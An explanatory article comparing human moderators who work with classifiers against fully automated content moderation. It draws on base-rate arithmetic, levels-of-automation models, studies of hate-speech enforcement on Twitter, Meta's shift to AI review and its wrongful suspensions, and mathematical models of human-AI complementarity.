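# Human Moderators Working with Machine Classifiers: How It Differs from Full Automation

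## What does it mean for a moderator to work with a classifier?

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding whether to remove them, label them, show them to fewer people or leave them alone. The people who decide, called moderators, may work for large companies or their contractors, or volunteer to look after a single forum. Users post far more than moderators can read, so large platforms also run classifiers, programs that assign a post to a category such as "hate speech". In an augmented intelligence setting, a moderator considers the classifier's output and makes the decision. Under full automation, the output takes effect without a person reviewing it first.

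### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A classifier typically gives each post a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts that more closely resemble known violations. "Go back where you came from" might score 0.83. Someone at the platform chooses a threshold, the score above which the software acts. At a threshold of 0.8, the software sends that post to a moderator or removes it.

A moderation decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a permitted post treated as a violation, such as a news report about a racist attack that the platform takes down. A false negative is a violation treated as permitted, such as a threat in local slang that stays up.

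Suppose a forum gets 10,000 posts a day, of which 100 break the rules. The base rate, the share of all posts that are violations, is 1%. If the classifier flags 150 posts and 60 of them are violations, its precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Its recall, the share of violations that it flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The other 90 flagged posts are false positives, and the 40 violations it misses are false negatives. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

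Those 90 false positives are less than 1% of the 9,900 permitted posts. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 1% for a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the relation is:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the same classifier is run on a queue in which 30% of posts are violations, and *r* and *f* stay the same, its precision rises from 40% to about 97%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows the base rate.

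Calibration, a separate property, is whether a score can be read as a probability. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 posts that score about 0.7 are violations. A classifier can rank posts sensibly and still be badly calibrated, so a moderator who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a violation may be wrong.

Classifiers can make many mistakes on real comments. Waterschoot and van den Bosch (2023), in *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom*, worked with NUjij, the comment section of a Dutch news site, on the opposite task of finding good comments for moderators to pin to the top of the page. Moderators had featured 8,262 of 821,408 posts, or about 1%. The most precise model had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.32, so moderators had featured a little over half of its picks, and it missed about two thirds of the featured comments. Moderators notice low precision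 quickly. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, mention that they once set a toxicity model to report comments on a Reddit forum. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

These counts assume a ground truth, a correct answer to score decisions against, but for some posts that answer is uncertain. When four NUjij moderators judged a sample of comments afresh, they did not choose 42.3% of those that moderators had originally featured. The answer is even less certain for slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups scored between 0.06 and 0.21. The sample is small and came from AI research networks,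 so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, if members of the targeted group disagree this much, some "false positives" are disputes about the right answer.

### One post, five arrangements

In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as eight images of text, attacking President Javier Milei's government and the people who would not protest against it. The second image supposed that the reader felt safe because they were not a woman, a retiree, a student, a gay man or a trans woman, and it used slurs for the last two. Meta, which owns Instagram, bans slurs that target people but allows them in posts that condemn hatred or use the word in an empowering way, if the intent is clear. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled in *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* (2025) that the rules allowed the poem, though it did not fit neatly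 under any one exception.

Classifiers are known to misjudge posts like this, because a person who condemns hateful words often has to repeat them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful or false statements with replies that rebut them, and found that statement and reply shared an unbroken run of 3.4 words on average. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, classed 20% of the rebuttals of hate as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful originals. GPT-4 did better, with error rates of 9% and 20%. These models are now old and the error margins are five to nine points, but the overlap in wording that causes the mistakes remains.

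Without a classifier, a moderator either reads everything, which is feasible on a small forum, or waits for users to report posts. Nobody reported the poem's second image, which had about 6,000 views, so on a platform that relied on reports, no moderator would have opened it and it would have stayed up. When a moderator does act, only a colleague or an appeal can stop or reverse the decision. The record contains the verdict and perhaps the rule behind it, and there is no record for posts that no moderator opened.

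A day after the poem was published, Meta's classifier flagged the second of the post's eight images and sent it to a moderator. In this arrangement the classifier acts first, but the moderator decides. A flag only puts a post in a queue, and the moderator can dismiss it. This moderator saw only that image and judged it a violation, so Meta removed it and put a strike on the account. A second reviewer agreed on appeal. Meta's policy staff read the whole poem and restored the image only after the Board had taken the case.

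When a classifier flags a post for a moderator, the platform has a record of both the flag and the moderator's verdict, so it can count how often moderators agree with the classifier. The record may not include the moderators' reasons. In a 2021 case, for example, two moderators in turn judged that an Indigenous artist's post was hate speech. The post presented an artwork about residential schools whose title quoted "Kill the Indian". Meta could not tell the Oversight Board why the same error had happened twice.

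The moderator here can also act only on what the software flags. The poem's fourth image contained one of the same slurs, but the software did not flag it, so no moderator reviewed it. If that image had been a real violation, the moderator would have had no chance to catch it.

A classifier can go further and recommend a verdict with reasons. Meta already uses large language models for a second opinion on posts flagged for removal, according to the Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*. Given the second image alone, such a model might return "remove: two slurs, no sign of condemnation", and the moderator would accept or reject that recommendation. The moderator could still stop the removal, but would have to reject an argument to do so. That argument would be fluent but wrong, because the model had not seen the other seven images. However, this arrangement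 leaves the fullest record, with the recommendation, the reasons and the final verdict, so an override is a disagreement on a stated point.

Another option is to let the classifier decide the clear cases and give a person the rest. With two thresholds, the platform might remove everything scoring above 0.95, leave up everything below 0.3 and queue the rest for a moderator. NUjij does something similar, using an automatic toxicity filter and having moderators check uncertain comments before they appear. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describes generative models in the same role.

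The poem would then go to a moderator if it scored 0.6, but would be removed without review if it scored 0.97, which two slurs in one short text could easily produce. A post that people find ambiguous can still get an extreme score, so this arrangement depends heavily on calibration. Outside the middle band, only an appeal or an audit can reverse the classifier's action, and the record contains a score and an action but no human verdict.

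Finally, the classifier can decide everything while a person sees only appeals. The image is removed immediately, and a person reviews it only if its author appeals. This is full automation because nobody reviews the post before it is removed. An appeal can undo a removal, although in the poem's case an appeal to a human reviewer did not. Violations that the classifier leaves up are harder to correct because their authors have no reason to appeal. The platform therefore has human verdicts only on posts whose authors chose to contest a decision. The digital-rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) asks companies to use automation to help moderators rather than replace them, and to have human moderators decide appeals. A platform could have humans decide appeals and still use automation to replace moderators everywhere else.

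### Where the term comes from

People were discussing how to augment intelligence long before social media. In 1956, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that machines could amplify intelligence. He reasoned that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right item from a set, and that machines can amplify a person's power of selection as they amplify physical power. Amplifying a moderator's power of selection is a fair description of what a review queue is for.

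In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the idea into a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems, and he listed four means of doing so: artifacts (tools, including computers), language, methodology and training. He treated the trained person and these means as one system. He at first rejected the label "intelligence amplifier" because he didn't plan to make anyone cleverer, but he accepted it when he came to view the amplified intelligence as belonging to the whole system.

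Engelbart's list helps locate what went wrong with the poem. The faults were in the artifact, a review tool that showed one image, and the methodology, Meta's guidance that front-line reviewers should not infer what a user means unless the intent is clear from the post itself. A more careful moderator could not have fixed either one. The Oversight Board concluded that either fault alone would have produced the wrong outcome and that together they made things worse.

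Engelbart used "augmented" to mean that people did better with the tools than without them. In moderation, "augmented intelligence" refers instead to who makes the decision, so whether moderators do better with a classifier has to be measured.

"Human-in-the-loop" is an even looser term. As Lai and colleagues note, it often refers to training, where people give a model input to improve it. Others use it for a person who accepts or rejects the model's output in live decisions. A contractor who labels old posts for a training set is in the loop in the first sense but has no say over live posts, so a company can promise a human in the loop without promising that a person will look at your post. A moderator may also override the classifier all day without anyone using those corrections to retrain it. If the platform keeps an override as a training example, it both decides the live case and helps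 train the model.

### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes finer distinctions, building on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. A classifier that recommends verdicts is at level 4 or 5, while moderation in which people see only appeals is above level 7.

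Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is more useful for moderation than the scale by itself. In the poem's case, a person chose the action, but the information was gathered almost wholly automatically, because software picked the image and the moderator could not see the others. The error entered at that stage, so someone who asks only whether a human decided would miss where it came from.

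A single platform can also operate at different levels for different tasks, so neither "automated" nor "human-moderated" accurately describes a site like NUjij. Its toxicity filter handles clear cases by itself, and moderators decide the uncertain ones. For featured comments, the model that Waterschoot and van den Bosch tested would give moderators a shortlist to choose from, which is about level 3.

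Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human control to automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other, when designers can aim for a lot of both. Reddit's AutoModerator is an example. Volunteer moderators write a rule, and the tool then deletes or reports every comment that matches it. When it deletes a comment, nobody reads it first, so the handling of that comment is fully automated. But the moderators wrote the rule and can withdraw it at any time. The scale's ten levels are therefore a poor guide to who controls the system, though they describe fairly well who handles an individual post.

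### What changes along the scale

Adding a moderator to a classifier changes who makes the errors. A classifier that decides alone tends to repeat a mistake on every similar post. A moderator can catch some of those mistakes, but can also make new ones, or accept a bad flag that they would have rejected if they had judged the post without seeing the flag. Adding a moderator therefore does not guarantee fewer errors in total.

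Having a moderator make the decision also affects who might be responsible for a mistake. Two people reviewed the poem and both got it wrong, after software had chosen what they saw and company guidance had limited what they could infer. It is not obvious that the moderator whose decision is on file is to blame. Under full automation, no moderator makes the decision, so the question of blame concerns the company directly.

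The last difference is whether anyone can observe a person relying on the classifier. Reliance is what a moderator does with the classifier's advice, as distinct from trust, which is how far they expect the advice to be right. Observing reliance takes at least two verdicts on the same post, one from the classifier and one from the moderator, and full automation produces only the classifier's. Even two verdicts may not be enough. Meta's software flagged the poem and the moderator removed it, but nobody can tell from those two facts whether the moderator deferred to the flag or would have removed an image with two slurs in it anyway.

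## Why not let the classifier decide alone?

A classifier can act within seconds of a post going up and costs far less than a moderator, but platforms still pay people to check it, mainly because it makes mistakes. It is often wrong about hate speech, largely because hate speech is rare.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 are hateful, a base rate of 0.3%. A classifier that catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 2,400 hateful posts (80% of 3,000) and 9,970 permitted ones (1% of 997,000). Its precision is therefore 2,400 out of 12,370, or 19%. If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, about four in five removals are mistakes.

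Now suppose moderators review all 12,370 flagged posts and judge 90% of each kind correctly. They remove 2,160 hateful posts and wrongly leave up 240. They also wrongly remove 997 permitted posts and keep the other 8,973. Of the 3,157 posts removed, 2,160 are hateful, so precision rises to 68%.

| | Hateful posts removed | Permitted posts removed | Precision | Wrong outcomes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
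| No moderation | 0 | 0 | – | 3,000 |
| Classifier alone | 2,400 | 9,970 | 19% | 10,570 |
| Classifier, then moderator | 2,160 | 997 | 68% | 1,837 |

If every mistake counts the same, the classifier alone does worse than no moderation at all. But a platform may weigh mistakes differently, since a threat that stays up may do much more harm than a joke that comes down. The moderators in this example let through 240 hateful posts that the classifier had caught, while saving 8,973 permitted posts from removal. To prefer the classifier alone, the platform would have to consider leaving up one hateful post worse than removing 37 permitted ones.

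The drawback of human review is the time it takes. At about 18 seconds a post, roughly the pace of professional moderators in one timing experiment, reviewing 12,370 posts takes about 62 hours. Reading all million posts at that pace would take 5,000 hours, so the classifier still saves nearly all of the work.

The 90% is an assumption and may be too high. The permitted posts in the queue are there because they resemble hate speech, so they are harder to judge than ordinary posts. If moderators are right only 80% of the time, they remove 1,920 hateful posts and 1,994 permitted ones, and precision is 49%, which is poor but still much better than 19%.

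In principle, a better classifier could reach 68% precision without moderators while still catching 80% of the hateful posts, but its false positive rate would have to be about 0.11% instead of 1%. Raising the threshold could lower the rate that far, but the classifier would then catch fewer hateful posts.

### A day of Twitter

Curated test sets are a poor guide to how bad that trade-off is for real classifiers, because they usually contain a far higher share of hate speech than a platform does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) instead started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets of a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed hands. For each of eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000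 weighted towards those with more likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000 tweets.

Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. "Offensive" tweets contained abusive or profane language but didn't attack a protected group, and the hate speech policy didn't prohibit them. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, close to the base rate in the example above. About 0.025% were violent hate speech, such as threats and calls for physical harm. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day in the eight languages.

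Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The 20% that had gone overstates Twitter's removals because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves, which the data don't separate out. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing, accounted for 8.6% of the hateful tweets. After adjusting for other features of the tweets, the researchers found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets and adult content 17 points more likely, while the difference for hate speech was close to zero. They found no sign that Twitter prioritized violent hate, although the sample contained too few violent tweets to reveal a small difference.

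Twitter might have left so much hate speech up because software couldn't find it, or because the company didn't employ enough people to act on what the software found. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers tested classifiers on the labelled tweets. For each language, they tried the five most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers and Perspective, the toxicity scorer, and kept whichever did best. They also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, without training it on the task.

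No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, which returned a verdict for each tweet rather than a score, achieved high recall only with very low precision. Performance was particularly poor in non-European languages. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful caused much of the problem. On average, they made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it, the same mistake that Gligorić and colleagues had documented in replies to hate speech.

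The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, that top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. If Twitter removed all 32,000 automatically, it would take down about 21 permitted tweets for every hateful one. But they would make a useful reading list for a moderator, because about one in 22 is hateful, compared with one in 345 across the platform.

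These figures also show that the real classifiers performed worse than the one in the worked example. The imaginary classifier found 80% of the hateful posts by flagging 1.2% of all posts, whereas the real ones had to flag 3.2% to find half.

### What enough moderators would cost

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators working with a classifier. Software ranks tweets by a combination of predicted hatefulness and engagement in the first ten minutes, and moderators work down the list from the top. The researchers deliberately assumed a labor-intensive process in which three moderators independently review every tweet, each at a rate of 100 tweets an hour. Each tweet therefore takes 108 seconds of work, six times the 18 seconds used above, so eight hours of moderator time covers only about 267 tweets.

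The researchers based staffing on the number of moderators the company reported for each language in late 2023, and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech. With that workforce, the simulated pair prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with reported numbers. English, French and German had enough moderators to reduce this engagement substantially, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were, in the researchers' words, "effectively unmoderated". Preventing most of the engagement with hateful tweets would have taken about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic.

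The researchers priced this labour at $20 an hour for English and adjusted the wage for purchasing power elsewhere. Preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate speech would cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. The same reduction in German would cost about $21 million, and the German law then in force had a maximum fine of €50 million. The total cost for all eight languages was 7.9% of revenue, which was not reliably below the UK's 10% limit.

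Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the technology is good enough and that so much hate speech stays online because of how platforms spend their money. The ranking results support this. But the simulation in effect treats a hateful tweet as dealt with once it reaches moderators, who would miss some in practice. The study's annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 out of 1 for agreement beyond chance. So the simulation gives a good estimate of how many hateful tweets would reach moderators, but a weaker one of how many correct decisions they would make.

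The comparison with fines also needs care, because a maximum fine affects a company's decisions only if the company expects to pay something close to it. German hate speech was no more likely to disappear than hate speech in languages without such a law, and the fines Germany imposed were for reporting and procedural failures.

Newer models might also do better alone. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and a platform can give its own models information that the researchers couldn't, such as an account's history. Tonneau and colleagues expect some of the difficulty to remain because people themselves disagree about where offensive language becomes hateful. That expectation is reasonable for borderline posts, but it applies less to flagrant ones, where a stronger model might safely act alone.

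### The case for automation

Hate speech is hard to moderate automatically. Spam is easier, and there is so much of it that the case for automation is close to unanswerable. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam at the start of 2025. If a moderator had spent 18 seconds on each, the work would have taken 1.8 million hours, or about 3,700 people working full time for three months. Nearly all of that time would have gone to confirming that the spam had been correctly identified.

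Facebook acted on just 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the same period. Moderators could check all of those in 17,000 hours, which is the work of about 34 people. The true number would be higher because moderators also read flagged posts that they leave up, but even with four flags for every removal, the work would take fewer than 150 people. For a company of Meta's size, scale is a good reason to automate spam removal but a much weaker reason to automate decisions about hate speech.

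Speed matters for every kind of violation. A scam does its damage when someone clicks on it, and a post that waits six hours for a moderator can collect views in the meantime. The simulation of Twitter assumed that moderators would act shortly after a post went up, which requires staff at all hours in every language, while a classifier can run continuously.

A classifier is also more consistent than human moderators, who get tired and interpret rules differently. If two users post the same text, the same model at the same threshold will usually treat them alike, while moderators often won't, as the fresh judgements at NUjij showed. But a fault in the system affects everyone at once, whereas a careless moderator affects only the posts they handle. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives across its platforms.

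Automation can also spare people from looking at terrible things. Moderators see graphic violence and sexual abuse as part of the job, often for low pay. Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Sama, a contractor that long moderated for Meta in Africa, has been called a "sweatshop" over its treatment of staff. Pairing moderators with a classifier may increase their exposure to abuse. In the worked example, a moderator who read posts at random would see one hateful post in every 333. In the classifier's queue, about one in five posts is hateful, and that share rises as the classifier improves.

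A platform that doesn't automate may not review the posts at all. This is most obvious outside the big European languages. Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. For someone who gets threats in a language with no moderators, a mediocre classifier might well be better than nothing. But classifiers tend to be weak in these languages, so the risk of wrongful removals is greatest where automation is most needed.

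### Meta's move to AI review

In January 2025 Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that using automated systems to scan for every kind of violation had "resulted in too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The company limited proactive scanning to illegal and severe material and relied more on user reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), this halved enforcement mistakes in the US, while most violations remained about as common. Engadget reported that Facebook's action against hateful content also fell to its lowest level since 2018. A platform that removes less content will make fewer wrongful removals even if its decisions are no more accurate.

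In March 2026, by contrast, Meta said that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. It reported early results in which the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. People would continue to write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

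By June, language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests from human reviewers, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% for some categories of violation by the end of 2026. Wallace (2026) reports these figures from the *Financial Times* in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Tonneau and colleagues cite TikTok's 2024 job cuts as part of the same shift away from human review.

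People familiar with the plans told the *Financial Times* that automation would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denies that cost is the motive and points to quality. It says that in its tests, the new systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

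These numbers weaken the simplest argument for keeping people. The base-rate arithmetic applies to a classifier that scans every post. A model that handles review requests has an easier task, since most of the posts it receives have presumably already drawn a flag or a complaint. In the worked example, 0.3% of all posts are hateful, but 19% of the posts in the queue are.

If a language model replaced the moderators in that example, and Meta's percentages applied to their results, it would remove 2,376 hateful posts instead of 2,160 and 867 permitted posts instead of 997. Precision would rise from 68% to 73%. This is only an illustration, because Meta hasn't said exactly what it counts as a mistake. The example shows that a second check is valuable when violations are rare, but not that a person has to do it.

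A second model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If both misread quoted slurs, both will flag a post that quotes one to condemn racism. People can also share a model's mistakes, as both reviewers of the Argentine poem did. But a moderator who knows the local slang or can open the rest of the thread has information that the classifier may have lacked.

Meta's figures compare AI with people, but a platform choosing between full automation and augmented intelligence needs to know how AI compares with people who can see its assessments. A model that beats moderators working alone might still do worse than the same moderators working with it. Or the moderators might override it mostly when it was right, and their involvement would make decisions worse. Meta says that before deploying a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers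 and requires the system to beat the company's current methods. That's a sensible test for deciding whether to replace the current process, but it doesn't show how well moderators would decide with the model's assessments in front of them.

The 13% is also an average. It could look good even if a system made many fewer mistakes on scams but more on political satire, or improved in English but got worse in Amharic. Wallace cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how they test such systems. According to heise online, some Meta staff complained that the company lacked adequate performance measures, which Meta disputes.

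Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a measure called enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). So precision did not fall as language models took over more of the reviewing, and on Instagram it seems to have risen. However, about one removal in eleven on Facebook was still a mistake, and the figures cover decisions by both people and machines. They also combine easy categories with hard ones, so they may be of little use for judging hate speech removals.

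The same report attributes a drop in nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, to language models. That would be a good result for automation if correct, but some of the drop could come from a change in measurement. In March, Meta said that it was starting to use AI to measure how common violations are, and that its next reports would reflect this.

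Training data is also a problem in the longer term. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says that Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If models handle 90% of a category, people make far fewer new decisions in it, while slang and the rules keep changing. Meta could have experts label a regular sample for training and auditing, but it would still need moderators, though many fewer.

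### Complaints and wrongful suspensions

Employees describe the change less favourably than the company does. According to Dupré's summary, several told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the move had been a "mess", and that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Some teams were down to half their former size, and one employee said that even users who know someone at Meta struggle to reach a person who can fix a mistake. These accounts are anonymous, come from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and include no error rates. They are consistent with the weakness in non-European languages that Tonneau and colleagues measured in other models.

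The available counts are hard to interpret. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. Wrongful takedowns may have become much more common, or more people may have heard of the group and reported to it. The recorded takedowns were also not necessarily mistakes.

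A moderation mistake can threaten a user's business. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the appeal as automated, although Meta had said that month that people would make the final decision in such appeals. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

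Meta replied that its older tools, not its new AI systems, had banned the five accounts in the *New York Times* investigation that Constantin summarises. If so, the bans are not evidence against the new systems, but they are still evidence about full automation, because the older tools also acted without a person checking first, and the owners then had trouble finding anyone to correct the mistake.

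During the autumn election campaigns, the timing of mistakes became important. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, in the middle of a national day of action. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting. The next day, Wallace reports, it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and had wrongly acted against the account.

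Ten days later, Instagram suspended a page that the Florida Senate candidate Angie Nixon used to reach Latino voters, while her campaign was posting from a rally. Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the page was back by the next morning. The notice gave Nixon until April 2027 to appeal, but the election was only a week away.

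The No Kings account triggered a security system that looks for suspicious activity, and the notice to Nixon cited rules on "account integrity", so neither suspension shows that a language model misread a post. Such systems have to act fast because a hijacked account can do a lot of damage before a moderator reviews it. But a large campaign can easily look like a hijacked account on its busiest day, when many people are posting at once. A person who checked the name and the date could probably have told the difference.

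In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained that Meta was restricting his posts in favour of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied favouring anyone and blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office thought this explanation was undermined because the errors had varied by candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. On 15 October a court told Meta to treat the two candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Wallace reports that Meta told the court about 17 measures, including having a person review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

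## When is the pair more accurate than either alone?

Human review of automatic restrictions, which Meta promised the Brazilian court, reduces errors only if the reviewer fixes more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 posts right, and a moderator reverses 60 of its 150 mistakes but also 80 of its correct verdicts. Together they get 830 posts right, 20 fewer than the classifier alone. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair is more accurate than either the moderator or the classifier alone.

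For the pair to be more accurate than either alone, the moderator has to know things the classifier doesn't, and has to be able to tell when to use their own judgement and when to follow the classifier. The second part seems to be harder. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to people and to AI models. One task was to judge whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions only the people were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either side had it would have been right 78% of the time.

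Actual rules for choosing between the two answers did much worse. The researchers tried many, mostly based on how confident each source was, and even the best rule for each set-up averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

Their results do give one reason to prefer a person to a second model as a check. Sonnet and Google's Gemini were more likely to be wrong together, with a correlation of 0.60 between their errors, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

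### A model of shared evidence

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model mathematically when pairing a person with an AI improves accuracy and when it reduces it. Their model covers any yes-or-no decision a person makes with AI advice, such as whether a post breaks the rules. Its simplest version assumes that both answers are equally likely, which is far from true of all posts on a platform but closer to true of those in a review queue.

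The evidence about a post consists of cues, such as a slur, an angry reply or something the author wrote last week. Each cue points to the right answer on average, but any one of them can mislead. The moderator sees some of the cues and the classifier has access to some, and each adds theirs up. A positive total favours "violation" and a negative total favours "permitted". (Formally, the total is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times likelier the cues would be if the post were a violation.) Four quantities then determine how well the pair does:

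- τ_H is the moderator's capability, which is the number of cues they see multiplied by how informative each cue is.
- τ_A is the same quantity for the AI.
- λ is the share of the AI's cues that the moderator already has.
- β is the weight that the moderator gives the AI's total. At β = 1 they take it at face value, and below 1 they discount it.

The moderator's total averages τ_H in the right direction, with a standard deviation of √(2τ_H). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives √(τ_H/2), so a moderator working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ_H/2)). Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The same formula with τ_A gives the AI's accuracy alone.

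Now suppose the moderator ignores the overlap and treats all of the AI's evidence as new, which economists call correlation neglect. They add β times the AI's total to their own. The pair is then right with probability Φ(r), where

r = (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A))

The top line is the average strength of the combined evidence, and the bottom line is its noise. Overlap between the moderator and the classifier appears only in the noise. If both have picked up the same misleading cue, the moderator counts it twice.

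When τ_H = 1, τ_A = 2 and β = 1, the moderator alone is right 76% of the time and the AI alone 84%. For the pair, r simplifies to 3/√(6 + 8λ).

| Overlap (λ) | r | Pair, ignoring the overlap | Pair, allowing for it perfectly | Most accurate in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 89% | 89% | Pair |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 86% | 86% | Pair |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 83% | 84% | AI alone |

In the last row, the moderator also has half of the AI's cues. Because the AI has twice as much evidence as the moderator, that half is everything the moderator knows, so the moderator would do best to follow the AI every time. Giving weight to their own opinion as well lowers accuracy from 84% to 83%. With these numbers, the pair is less accurate than the AI alone once λ passes 0.375.

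Kong and colleagues divide the possible combinations of capability and overlap into three regions. In the complementarity region, the pair is most accurate, as in the first two rows. In the automation region, the AI alone is most accurate, as in the last row. In the impairment region, the person alone is most accurate, and the AI's advice makes them less accurate.

For someone who ignores overlap, impairment requires λ to be above 1 − β/2 and τ_A to be below τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β. At β = 1, this means that the person already has more than half of the AI's cues and that the AI is less capable than they are. Automation begins when τ_A reaches

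τ_H(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

With λ = 0.25 and β = 1, that is about 2.7 times τ_H, where the AI alone is right 88% of the time.

A person who correctly allowed for the overlap and gave the AI the right weight would never do worse than either source alone, so in this model every loss comes from how people combine the evidence. That is a strong simplification, because real moderators also get tired, rush and misread the rules.

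### Why a better classifier can make a worse partner

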